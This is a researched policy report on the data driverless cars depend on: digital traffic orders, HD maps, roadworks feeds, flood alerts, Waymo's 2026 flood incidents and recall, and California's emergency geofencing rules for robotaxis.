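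The department tested the data model in stages. Eight local authorities took part in the first validation in 2019 and 2020, and a later round used real orders from four authorities. More than 30 organizations then joined a private trial of the service, according to TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025), before the department opened a public beta in late 2025. The department says that the model can encode "a significant majority" of orders. It also warns that the model may contain errors and change without notice, which is a problem for companies that want to build safety-related products on it.

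The legal requirement has taken longer. The government consulted on draft regulations between January and March 2025. HAUC(UK)'s *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders* (2025) notes that more than 87% of respondents to an earlier consultation had supported the proposal. Soni and colleagues (2025) expected every new order to be digital by that summer. *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs* (Moran, 2025) reports that in July 2025, with no deadline in place, a group of technology companies and motoring bodies asked the minister to set one.

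Section 93 came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. That gave ministers the power to make the regulations, but at the end of September 2026 the regulations had not yet gone before Parliament. In *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, AppyWay, which sells software for producing digital orders, expected a vote soon and about twelve weeks for councils to comply afterwards. AppyWay also tells councils that the Act "already" makes standardised data a legal requirement, but no council has a duty to publish until the regulations take effect.

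According to AppyWay, the duty will apply to new orders. Older orders would then enter the database only if councils choose to convert them, and many restrictions on English streets are decades old. Until councils have converted their older orders, a car will be unable to assume that a street with no record has no restrictions. This limitation will matter more to driverless cars than any detail of the data format.

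### Encoding a bus lane

A machine can use a rule when each part of the rule has its own field. The table below is a simplified encoding of the extended bus lane for a fictional council. It does not follow the exact layout of the D-TRO model.

| Field | Value | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Northam County Council | The car cannot check that the issuer has power over this road, and the handler does not know whom to ask about a mismatch |
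| Reference | NCC-2026-0412 | A later amendment cannot replace this record, so two versions of the rule remain in circulation |
| Action | Amends order NCC-2019-0087 | Cars treat the old hours and the new hours as separate rules |
| In force | From 2 November 2026, no end date | Cars apply the rule before it is law |
| Place | Station Road, northbound, lane nearest the kerb, from Mill Lane to Park Street (420 m) | Without the lane, cars treat the whole road as closed |
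| Time | Monday to Friday, 07:00 to 10:00 local time, including public holidays | Cars avoid the lane all day and all week |
| Vehicles barred | All motor vehicles | The software does not know whether the rule concerns cars, lorries or bicycles |
| Exemptions | Buses with ten or more seats, licensed taxis, emergency vehicles, and any vehicle crossing the lane to turn or reach a property | Buses avoid their own lane, and a car cannot turn into a hotel driveway |

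Once the fields are complete, software can combine them into a formula and evaluate it using the car's position, the car's type and the time. A private car in the kerb lane at 9:40 on a Tuesday meets every condition and has no exemption, so it must leave the lane. The same car may legally cross the lane to enter the hotel.

Most of the omissions in the table make the car stricter than the law. The lane is closed for 15 hours a week, but a car without the time field would avoid it for all 168. That wastes road space and may delay passengers, but it rarely endangers anyone. Without the "in force" date, a car would also obey a new rule before it took effect. Without the end date of a temporary order, cars would stay off a street long after the works had finished.

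An incomplete field can be worse than a missing one, because the software still returns an answer. Suppose the record gives 07:00 to 10:00 without "local time", and the car's software reads the times as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), a common default in computing. British clocks match UTC in winter but are an hour ahead in summer, so in summer the car treats the lane as closed from 08:00 to 11:00 local time. At 07:30 on a July morning it drives in the lane illegally, and the software reports no error because every field in the record is filled in.

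The term "licensed taxis" could cause a similar problem. A robotaxi company would benefit from reading the exemption to include its vehicles, and the council may never have considered whether they qualify. The council has to decide, preferably in the order itself, because the translator cannot settle the question by choosing a convenient code.

The D-TRO model prevents some of these omissions. The Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* specifies that a record must contain exactly one action type and one reference, and that an order the authority has made must include the date it comes into force. The authority may choose any format for the reference, which has to be unique only among its own orders. Two councils can therefore both have an order numbered 12, so a program needs both the authority's name and the number to tell them apart. Another field identifies the authority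 that currently maintains the record.

Checks like these detect a missing date but accept a wrong one. If a clerk enters 17:00 instead of 07:00 and the closing time shifts to match, the record still passes the checks even though the rule is wrong. To catch the error, someone has to compare the record with the order, or a passing car has to detect that the sign differs from the record.

### What the European road authorities found

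Soni and colleagues studied how well authorities can produce such records. They reviewed earlier research, held a workshop with five national road authorities in November 2024, and received seven questionnaires, mainly from other authorities and consultancies. Together the responses covered eleven countries. The study collected reports from officials and specialists but did not compare records with streets, so it gives no error rate.

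Sweden's national collection holds about 240,000 local orders, which authorities must deliver as PDF files that machines cannot easily read. More than 300 agencies and municipalities make these rules, and only some use digital tools that produce data along with the order. An error rate of 1% would leave about 2,400 wrong orders in the collection. Finland has no central database of local orders.

The study found two causes of poor quality. First, even where source data exists, it is often too incomplete or unreliable to digitise. Second, two translators may encode similar orders differently, because national authorities have to interpret abstract legal wording before they can encode it and local authorities have a great deal of freedom in how they write their orders. Better software would help little with either problem. Soni and colleagues recommend more uniform procedures for making the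 orders, which would mean changing the routines of hundreds of municipal offices.

The project identified funding as a significant obstacle but did not estimate the cost of the work. Denmark reported that digital traffic rules had little political attention and therefore few resources, and that it was concentrating on what European law required. CEDR's data strategy, which draws on the same project, cites high benefit-cost estimates for digitalisation but concludes that tight budgets will not cover every use. CEDR's *Final Programme Report* also rates digital models of the road network as high value for money. Both documents assess digital road management in general, including the upkeep of bridges and road surfaces, so they are weak evidence about traffic orders.

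In September 2026 the Department for Transport confirmed a one-off payment of £37,000 to every highway authority in England, about £5.9 million in all, to meet the cost of the new duty. Each authority receives the same amount whatever its size, so the figure is a rough guide that reflects a budget more than measured costs. AppyWay, a supplier, reports that Cambridgeshire County Council halved the time it spends producing orders after going digital. A supplier has reason to choose its best customer as an example, but even half that saving would matter to a small team.

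Because money is limited, the authorities favour starting with simple, valuable rules. Five of the eleven countries put speed limits first. Speed limits have few exemptions, and European carmakers already need the data for the speed-warning systems that new cars must have. According to Soni and colleagues, the European deadlines for digital speed limits are December 2025 for the main trans-European routes and December 2028 for all public roads. Britain's respondent instead put prohibited movements first, such as no-entry signs and one-way streets. That choice makes sense for driverless cars, since driving the wrong way up a one-way street is usually more dangerous than driving slightly too fast.

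### Whether the sign or the database should prevail

At 9:40, a car approaching the extended bus lane is barred from it according to the database but allowed in according to the plate. In England the law is the sealed order, and the database and the plate are both copies of it. The car cannot consult the order as it drives past, so its designers have to decide whether it will follow the database or the plate.

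One argument for the database is that cameras cannot read a sign that is hidden or around the next corner. Electronic rules reach the car before it chooses its route, and the authority can sign them digitally. Road operators told Soni and colleagues that relying on sensors might prove error-prone in the long run. A single database of speed limits would also give every manufacturer the same limit for the same road. Several road administrations have concluded that driverless vehicles cannot know the rules at every place and time unless governments publish them electronically. An ISO expert reported this view to a UN working group on vehicle regulation in January 2023, according to the meeting record that accompanies CEN's *Management of Electronic Traffic Regulations (METR)* (2023).

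Some participants at the same meeting raised objections. When the Norwegian expert asked whether the industry needed electronic rules before it could develop driverless cars, the Dutch expert replied that a central store would certainly help with certification but was not a precondition. The carmakers' representative expected driverless cars and central rule data to arrive gradually, side by side. Events have supported them so far, since Waymo built its fleet in the United States, which has no national database of local traffic orders. But its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, so its record is weak support for relying on signs alone.

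The case for signs is stronger as long as people drive. Human drivers act on signs, as do cyclists deciding whether the kerb lane is safe, and both find it harder to predict a driverless car that obeys a different rule. Signs also work without a data connection. A wrong sign misleads drivers on one street, while a faulty software update at a translator could change the rules for every connected car in a county overnight. Soni and colleagues conclude that physical signs and markings will remain necessary until human-driven vehicles are gone from the roads, and that driverless cars benefit from having both physical and digital sources.

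A car with both sources still needs a way to handle conflicts between them. Following the stricter rule works for the bus lane, where the car stays out until 10, but it works badly for speed limits. If the database still holds a 30 mph limit from roadworks that ended last week, and the signs now show 70, a car that slows to 30 risks being hit from behind. In that case, the car should follow the signs and the traffic and report the mismatch.

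Whether the sign or the database should take precedence therefore depends on the rule. The sign should generally decide how the car behaves among other road users, since they are all relying on it. The database is more useful for planning, and for keeping the car out of places it has no need to enter. Soni and colleagues found that the law does not settle how responsibility for an accident caused by a mapping error falls on road authorities, map companies and vehicle makers. England's description of its records as extracts suggests that an operator whose car followed a wrong record could not claim to have obeyed the law. Operators will probably keep checking the data against the street while that remains true.

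## Supplying maps, road closures and weather

A digital record of a bus lane order helps a car only if the car can determine which lane it is in. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, and a traffic lane is about three and a half metres wide. Most robotaxi operators solve this problem with a high-definition map, a three-dimensional survey of the road accurate to a few centimetres. They also record other information on the map, such as roadworks and streets that flood.

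### What a high-definition map holds

Engineers divide the map into layers. The geometric layer records the road surface, kerbs, walls and poles, which survey vehicles measure with laser scanners. A car finds its position by shifting its live scan over this layer until the two match. The lane layer records the edges and centre line of each lane and which lanes lead into which others. Another layer holds signs, stop lines, crossings and traffic signals, each linked to the lanes it governs. At a junction with six signal heads, the car can look for the two that apply to its lane instead of working out which ones apply as it approaches.

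Speed limits, turn bans and closures belong to a layer that operators can change without a new survey. To record the ramp closure, an operator would change only this layer, not the geometry.

Streets change without notice, so the cars in a fleet also check the map for errors. Each car compares its sensor readings with the map and reports mismatches, such as a lane line half a metre from its mapped position. The operator's servers combine reports from several cars, and staff or software then decide whether to update the map and send the new version to the fleet.

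Pooling reports from several cars reduces false alarms. If each passing car wrongly reports a missing sign 5% of the time and the mistakes are independent, three cars in a row will do so about once in 8,000 times (0.05³). But a lorry parked in front of the sign all afternoon would mislead all three. Waiting for a third report also delays map updates when the road really has changed, particularly on quiet streets. Until the map is updated, each car needs a rule for what to do when its sensor readings don't match the map, such as slowing down and relying on the sensors.

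### Maps that carry permission to drive

A carmaker that sells to the public usually buys its map data, so it and the map companies need a shared format. NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes how one such format handles the operational design domain (ODD). A server collects information from road infrastructure, vehicles and human supervisors, and marks each road or lane as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for automated driving. The car receives only the result, so it does not have to process the raw data.

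A mark can apply to a single type of system. The format covers more than 26 standard types, from simple warnings up to level 4, and makers can add their own. A stretch of motorway could therefore be open to a lane-keeping assistant but closed to a driverless car. A mark can also depend on the time of day or day of the week, so a reversible lane can open and close on schedule without a map update.

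The system must never switch on in a lane marked PROHIBITED. In a lane marked ALLOWED, the car must still carry out its own safety check with its sensors. An outdated PROHIBITED mark therefore causes some inconvenience, while the car's check may catch an outdated ALLOWED mark.

This arrangement suits a car with a person in the driver's seat, because the rule concerns when to switch the system on. If the mark changes while a driverless car is already in the lane, the car also needs instructions for leaving. The mark doesn't include a reason either. A car that received a flood warning for one road could take more care at a dip in the next street, but PROHIBITED affects only the roads the server has marked. NDS.Live also lets suppliers decide by fixed rules, AI or human judgement, so two suppliers may mark the same road differently.

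### Roadworks in a common format

Roadworks are among the most frequent causes of map changes, and each US agency has tended to publish them in its own format, as Caltrans does. The US Department of Transportation developed the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) to give agencies a common format. A WZDx feed is a file that software fetches at regular intervals. It identifies the publisher and contains one record for each stretch of affected road. The table shows a simplified record for the closed ramp, with invented entries.

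| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Work zone |
| Place | Line of coordinates along the ramp, with road name and direction |
| Effect on traffic | All lanes closed |
| Lanes | One lane, type "entrance ramp", status "closed" |
| Start and end | 21:00 to 05:00 |
| Start time confirmed | Yes |
| End time confirmed | No |
| Position confirmed | No |
| Workers present | Yes |
| Last update | 21:40 |

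An operator can use the confirmation entries to judge how far to trust the rest of the record. An agency can fill in most of the record from a permit, which contains only what the contractor planned. A confirmed start means a person or device at the site has reported that work has begun. Some arrow boards, the lighted panels that direct drivers out of a lane, can send this report when the crew switches them on. The position in the table is unconfirmed, so the cones may stand some distance from the mapped line.

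Agencies choose whether to publish, so coverage varies. A state's feed may cover its highways and omit city streets, where utility companies also dig. There are few measurements of how often the records match the road, and an operator may have to check this itself by comparing each record with what its cars find. As with England's digital orders, a street without a record may still be closed.

Even a leading operator could have made better use of advance notice. After its cars entered freeway work zones in Phoenix, Waymo told NHTSA that its remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones.

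### How much map a car needs

Tesla and the British company Wayve have built driving systems that rely mainly on learned models and need little more than the kind of map in a navigation app. The models work out the lanes from camera images as the car moves. One argument for this approach is that it avoids the cost of detailed maps. The United States has about four million miles of public road, and a company that sells cars nationwide would have to survey them all and keep the survey current. A car that drives by detailed map also works only where its maker has mapped. Another argument is that people can drive in cities they have never visited.

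Robotaxi operators face a smaller mapping problem because they serve limited areas. A detailed map lets the car plan for a junction it cannot yet see and helps it catch errors when its cameras misread a worn lane marking. In snow, the car can work out its position from mapped walls and poles even if the lane lines are invisible. Human drivers new to a city also miss turns and stop in the wrong lane, so their ability to drive without detailed maps is weaker evidence than it first appears that cars can do the same.

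The strongest objection to detailed maps is that they can introduce errors. If crews move a lane overnight, a car that relies on the map may follow the old lane with high confidence, and every car in the fleet may do the same. The objection is much weaker if the car treats the map as a prediction and gives priority to its sensors when the two disagree. Many designs now fall between relying on a detailed map and using none, with learned models that detect lanes and take a stored map as an additional input.

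Instructions about places do not need centimetre accuracy. A car with no high-definition map can still obey an order to avoid a road if its navigation map identifies the road. The flooding cases of 2026 show how useful such orders are and how much they depend on someone knowing which roads to avoid.

### Official weather alerts

Floods are hard to map because they can form in minutes. Operators follow forecasts, radar and rain gauges, along with alerts from the US National Weather Service. The agency issues a flash flood watch when conditions favour flooding, and a warning when flooding is imminent or under way. It publishes each alert as data that includes the type, severity, expiry time and affected area. Software can automatically compare the affected area with the operator's service area.

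On 25 December 2025, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service because of the severity of an early-morning flash flood warning, the company told KTVU in *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. A warning can cover a whole city even though water collects in only a few low places, so a citywide pause takes many cars off dry streets. The pause protects cars only if the warning comes before the flooding.

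### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

Waymo began service in San Antonio in February 2026, across 60 square miles. In early April, floodwater stranded one of its empty cars near McCullough Avenue, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). On 20 April, the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, as KSAT reported in *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026).

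That day another empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt.

The car's sensors and software had therefore detected water that might be impassable. The failure was that the car only slowed down in response. Waymo did not explain this choice. Slowing is reasonable on most wet roads, and stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, so the designers may have been weighing that risk against the danger of driving into the water.

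Speed also makes the judgement harder. At 0.4 g, the limit for a planned stop in the draft standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, a car needs about 41 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 16 metres from 25 mph. At 40 mph, it must therefore assess the water from more than 40 metres away. From that distance, a roof sensor two metres above the road views the surface at an angle of less than 3 degrees, where water acts much like a mirror. Laser pulses mostly bounce away from the car, and the camera records a reflection of the sky. The car may detect the water but be unable to tell how deep it is.

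A high-definition map could in principle supply the depth of floodwater. If the edge of the water crosses the road at a point that the map shows is 35 centimetres above the bottom of an underpass, still water at the bottom is 35 centimetres deep. The method fails if the road has changed under the water, and AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) warns that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and fast currents. Waymo's recall report does not mention any estimate of depth.

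### The recall and its interim remedy

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its fleet out of conditions that raised the risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. On 24 April, its Safety Board decided to recall the 3,791 driving systems installed across all Waymo vehicles capable of driverless operation. All of them had already received the interim remedy.

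Waymo could narrow its ODD within hours because it owned every affected car and did not have to rewrite and test the driving software. But the restriction did not fix how the cars responded to deep water, so a car that met it outside the restricted times and places might still slow down and drive in.

Too much caution can also block traffic. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that in early May a Waymo stopped at water on North Lamar in Austin and blocked its lane, although witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through easily. If a car cannot judge depth, making it stop more readily will prevent some accidents like the one in San Antonio but cause more obstructions like the one in Austin. The car needs better information about the water to reduce both.

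### Atlanta, 20 May 2026

Exactly a month after the San Antonio accident, an afternoon downpour flooded Atlanta. Debris had clogged the storm drains, and the water submerged several ordinary vehicles. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty Waymo became stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood watch, warning or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. Waymo had interim restrictions in place but had not yet received the information that should have activated them.

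Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts were only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. More inputs would help if one of them, such as a neighbourhood rain gauge, responded faster than the others, but rainfall data alone could not have revealed the clogged drains. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. Weather-based limits offer no protection against a burst main on a dry day, so the car itself has to recognise the water and stop.

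A passenger's experience that afternoon suggests that some cars did not do this reliably. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, got stuck in water three times on a trip that normally took 20 minutes:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park.
- About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself.
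- Under a bridge it took the right-hand lane, which held more water than the left, where other cars were getting through.

The second incident differs from the one in San Antonio because Knudsen did not notice the car slow down before the water. So the car may not have detected the flood at all, though only Waymo's logs could confirm this. In the first incident, the car apparently had no information that the car park was under water.

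According to Knudsen, a customer service agent had to reverse the car out twice. This is hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement to Congress that it does not drive its cars remotely. But a passenger cannot easily tell whether a person is steering or has suggested a path for the software to follow.

### Pausing whole cities

After Atlanta, Waymo used the broadest restriction available, suspending service in entire cities. On 21 May it halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio had been suspended since April, Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. On 22 May Waymo attributed the Texas suspensions to forecasts of severe weather, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Nashville brought the total to six cities by 25 May, Semafor reported in *Waymo suspends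 services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

An operator can pause service citywide without information about individual streets, so a pause is the safest response when it does not trust its information, but it becomes expensive if storms are frequent. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that a short pause was responsible, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". Smith expected Waymo to need more data from flooded roads, probably from many miles of supervised or manual driving.

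Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September, after about five months, with a few dozen cars and a waiting list, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The company had adjusted its alerts to react faster to heavy rain, and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route. The recall began before the Atlanta storm and restricted cars that stayed in service, so CultureMap San Antonio is wrong that Waymo withdrew all 3,791 vehicles nationwide after that storm. AccuWeather also found Waymo operating normally outside the suspended cities. Waymo opened the San Antonio service to everyone on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

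### San Francisco, 18 November 2026

Waymo had notice of the San Francisco storm. It had monitored the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and contacted the local emergency agencies, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city centre received 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as it normally gets in all of November.

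Reducing a fleet exposes fewer cars to floodwater, but each remaining car faces the same danger unless the operator also removes the risky streets from its routes. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five Waymos stopped on flooded streets. One blocked the lane with the least water at Oak and Cole Streets. At Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, a passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, sat in a stopped car for half an hour before the company's staff moved it remotely to the right-hand lane.

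Waymo suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. and told riders in its app that cars would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The service resumed the next day. Although Waymo had an accurate forecast and responded early, it stopped the service only after cars had stalled. The forecast predicted heavy rain, but not which intersections would flood.

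The stalled cars may also reflect a change in behaviour since April. A car that stops at a flooded intersection avoids being swept away, which is an improvement on the San Antonio response, but it blocks the street during an emergency. It is unclear from the reports whether the software stopped these cars or the water disabled them.

Five days later, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo closed its Bay Area service ahead of the storm, citing forecasts of severe rain, public safety advisories and the year's highest tides, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). Lurie had been in talks with the company for several days and had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel. Waymo gave no date for resuming service, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

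Tidal flooding is much easier to plan for than flooding from cloudbursts. Tables give the times and heights of tides long in advance, although wind and low air pressure can raise the water further. An operator could combine a tide table with surveyed street heights to identify many of the coastal roads at risk and keep cars running on higher streets. Flooding from rain on clogged drains cannot be predicted as precisely, and the November storm threatened the city with both kinds.

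### Whether Waymo has filed a final remedy

Waymo said in its May recall report that it was still developing a final remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report describing it. No such report was publicly known by early December 2026, though Waymo may have filed one that went unnoticed. For the later construction-zone recall, Waymo did file a description of a completed software remedy.

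The updates made before the return to San Antonio may be part or all of the final remedy. The most important open question is whether a Waymo on a fast road now stops when it detects water it may be unable to cross. A published description could settle this, but without one, outsiders cannot tell how much the fleet still depends on forecasts, alerts and map restrictions to avoid floods.

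## Keeping the information current and clearing machines from an emergency

A driverless car can act on closures, weather limits and flood markings only after it receives them. An operator has to send every change to thousands of moving cars over mobile networks that sometimes fail, and withdraw each closure when the street reopens. Emergencies leave the least time for this. Since July 2026, police officers, firefighters and dispatchers in California have been able to order a robotaxi company to keep its cars away from an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order on to them.

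### How a change reaches every car

Suppose an operator's server keeps a list of all current restrictions, and adding the ramp closure at 21:00 makes it version 5,012. A car still on version 5,011 downloads only the change. Because a mobile network can deliver messages out of order, the car also uses the version numbers to tell which change is newer. It may receive an extension of the closure to 06:00 before the original closure, which ends at 05:00. If it kept whichever message arrived last, it would treat the ramp as open an hour early. Instead, it discards the message with the lower number.

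Each restriction also needs an expiry time, just as a temporary traffic order needs an end date. But a car that doesn't receive an extension may return while the crew is still working.

The server needs a confirmation from each car, preferably sent after the car has checked its current route against the new list. A car can download a closure and still be following a route it planned before the closure. If a car does not confirm, the server resends the update, and after several failures staff can see which car is driving without the update.

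A car that receives no updates cannot tell whether nothing has changed or its connection has failed. Engineers solve this with a heartbeat, a short message that the server sends at fixed intervals with the current version number. A car that misses several heartbeats should treat its restrictions as still in force and its permissions as possibly lapsed. It would keep avoiding the ramp after the closure was due to expire, in case it had missed an extension, and it would stop relying on any clearance that the operator could have withdrawn. It could still finish its trip on ordinary streets. Stopping at once would be a poor default, because a network failure would then stop every car in the district, as the San Francisco power cut nearly did.

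California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state adopted in April 2026, requires the maker of a driverless car to monitor the connection continuously and use a redundant communications network. The maker must also describe what the car does when the connection fails or degrades, but the department does not prescribe the behaviour.

When a traffic law or local ordinance changes, the maker must have a software update available by the date the change takes effect. Map updates must be available "on a continual basis", with no deadline, and the maker has to consider reliable public information only "when appropriate". An operator could therefore argue that it complies whether it learns of a closure within a minute or the next morning. The rule is stricter for cars that other people own or lease. The maker must not let such a car drive itself on public roads until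 the car has installed every update that the maker has validated and released.

### The arithmetic of staleness

A simple formula shows how much the delay matters:

uninformed encounters per day = new closures per day × hours before the fleet knows × fleet vehicles passing each site per hour

An uninformed encounter happens when a car reaches a closure that is missing from its data and so depends on its own sensors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a city has 20 new closures a day, three fleet vehicles pass each site every hour, and on-board perception misses 1% of closures.

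| Delay before the fleet knows | Uninformed encounters per day | A car enters a closure about every |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 × 0.5 × 3 = 30 | 3 days |
| 5 minutes | 20 × 0.083 × 3 = 5 | 20 days |
| 2 minutes | 20 × 0.033 × 3 = 2 | 50 days |

Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to two reduces the number of entries by a factor of 15. To get the same result from better perception alone, the operator would have to cut the miss rate from 1% to about 0.07%. By the same formula, doubling the fleet in the same city doubles the number of entries unless the delay or the miss rate falls.

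Closures that nobody reports do more harm than closures reported late. Suppose reports of 19 closures reach the fleet within two minutes, but a crew never reports the twentieth, which lasts eight hours. The 19 produce about two encounters a day and the unreported one produces 24 (1 × 8 × 3). The total is nearly as high as if every closure were reported half an hour late.

The cars can correct most of this themselves. If the first car to detect the cones reports them and the operator informs the rest of the fleet within two minutes, the unreported closure causes about one encounter instead of 24. This depends on the first car recognising the closure. The 1% miss rate is only an average, and if the software misreads a particular arrangement of cones every time, no car will report it and three cars an hour will drive in until a person intervenes.

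### What an emergency directive must contain

Road crews often know their plans weeks ahead, but fires start without warning. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) created a fast channel for emergencies, effective 1 July 2026. It lets an official send a geofencing directive, which the statute calls an "emergency geofencing message", to a company whose vehicles operate with no human operator on board.

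Dispatchers, police officers and first responders may issue a directive, and the list is not exhaustive. The statute does not require a minimum rank or a supervisor's approval. The emergency must be a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

The directive has to identify a location and set an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official may give the location as a street address, an intersection, coordinates or in any other customary way, and may use any commonly available means of communication, so dispatchers working under pressure can use the tools they already have. The statute does not require the official to give a radius, so for a directive such as "fire at Fifth and Main, one hour," someone at the company, or its software, has to decide how far the geofence extends.

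When Austin, Texas, expects many emergency vehicles at an incident, it emails the driverless car companies and asks them to stay at least 1,000 feet (about 305 metres) away for at least an hour, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. Because the city specifies a distance, companies don't have to guess which area to avoid. A fixed distance will sometimes be too large or too small, but an official can correct it later.

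California's system also has to be set up in advance. An official who wants to issue directives has to notify each company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A city that gave notice on the day the law took effect could have waited until mid-August for that information. Each company may also set up its own channel, so a dispatcher in a city with three operators may have to send three messages.

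The law also requires each company to run an emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and a person with an overview of the fleet must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must have a voice link that connects an official standing beside it to remote staff, also within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to hold the car still, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Making the car move this way comes close to the remote driving that Waymo says it does not use.

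### How long the area stays closed

The DMV calls the area covered by a directive an "avoidance area". Its April 2025 draft prohibited driverless cars from operating there until the agency that issued the directive allowed them back (California DMV, 2025). Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). Under the adopted version, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for the initial duration, or for an extended one if the official specifies it.

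The expiry problem also applies to emergency directives. Under the draft, a dispatcher who forgot to lift a directive would have kept robotaxis off a street long after the crews had left, and the company would have lost some trips. Under the adopted rule, a dispatcher who forgets to extend a directive lets robotaxis back in while the fire is still burning, which can put a car among firefighters. A reminder from the company ten minutes before expiry would remove most of that risk, but neither the statute nor the DMV's emergency provisions require one.

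The California DMV also rewrote its definitions of "emergency" and "emergency geofencing message" to match the statute. In its public announcement, which is closer to the draft, the department said that cars may not enter the area "for the duration of the incident" and that any car already inside must leave.

### What two minutes means on the street

The company has two minutes after receiving the message to issue its direction to the fleet, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026) incorrectly states that the cars have to clear the area within 120 seconds.

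At 40 km/h a car travels 11.1 metres a second, or about 1.3 km in two minutes. If the company takes two minutes to relay a dispatcher's message, a robotaxi more than a kilometre from a fire when the message arrives could reach the hoses before it receives any information. It would cover the 305 metres in from the edge of an Austin-sized circle in the last 27 seconds.

The delay before a dispatcher sends a directive may be longer than the two minutes the law allows after it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the dispatcher sends the directive eight minutes after the first fire engine blocks the street. The fleet then learns of the closure after ten minutes, and the legal limit covers only the last two. Software that drafts a directive as soon as a dispatcher sends several engines to one address would probably save more time than a stricter deadline for the company. Until the directive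 arrives, each car has to recognise flashing lights, hoses and hand signals on its own.

A directive to leave also doesn't help a car that has no way out. KQED (2026) reported that after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. An order to stay away, issued several hours earlier, would have worked, but a scheduled fireworks show is hard to classify as a sudden and unexpected emergency.

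San Francisco used a different method for Fleet Week, its annual naval celebration, in October 2026. The city's transport agency announced that robotaxis could not enter part of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Conventional taxis, Uber and Lyft could still serve the area. Because the agency published the boundaries in advance, robotaxi companies could add them to their maps before the crowds arrived.

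### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Robotaxis were obstructing emergency crews before California's emergency provisions took effect. At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman attacked people outside a bar in Austin. A Waymo stopped across a road and held up emergency responders until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). Videos the city played at a later meeting showed the car blocking an ambulance about a block and a half from the bar. They also showed a second Waymo stopped among pedestrians.

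Waymo said it had since updated its geofencing for significant events to match or exceed what the city asks for. That change would help with cars that have not yet reached a scene. Austin's responders also complained that the cars did not understand hand signals and did not stay away from active scenes. Matt Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, said Waymo had not accepted his offer to set up hose lines and intersections for it to practise with. Waymo said it continually updates its emergency procedures using feedback from local partners.

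During the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. According to the SFCTA, they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials could not reach the company that night until the mayor personally called. At the hearing in March, Waymo project manager Sam Cooper accepted full responsibility for the "communication gaps". In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, a League of California Cities article, Conklin (2026) reports that dispatchers have waited up to 53 minutes. The 30-second rule addresses that failure if the company has enough staff to handle a surge of calls during an emergency.

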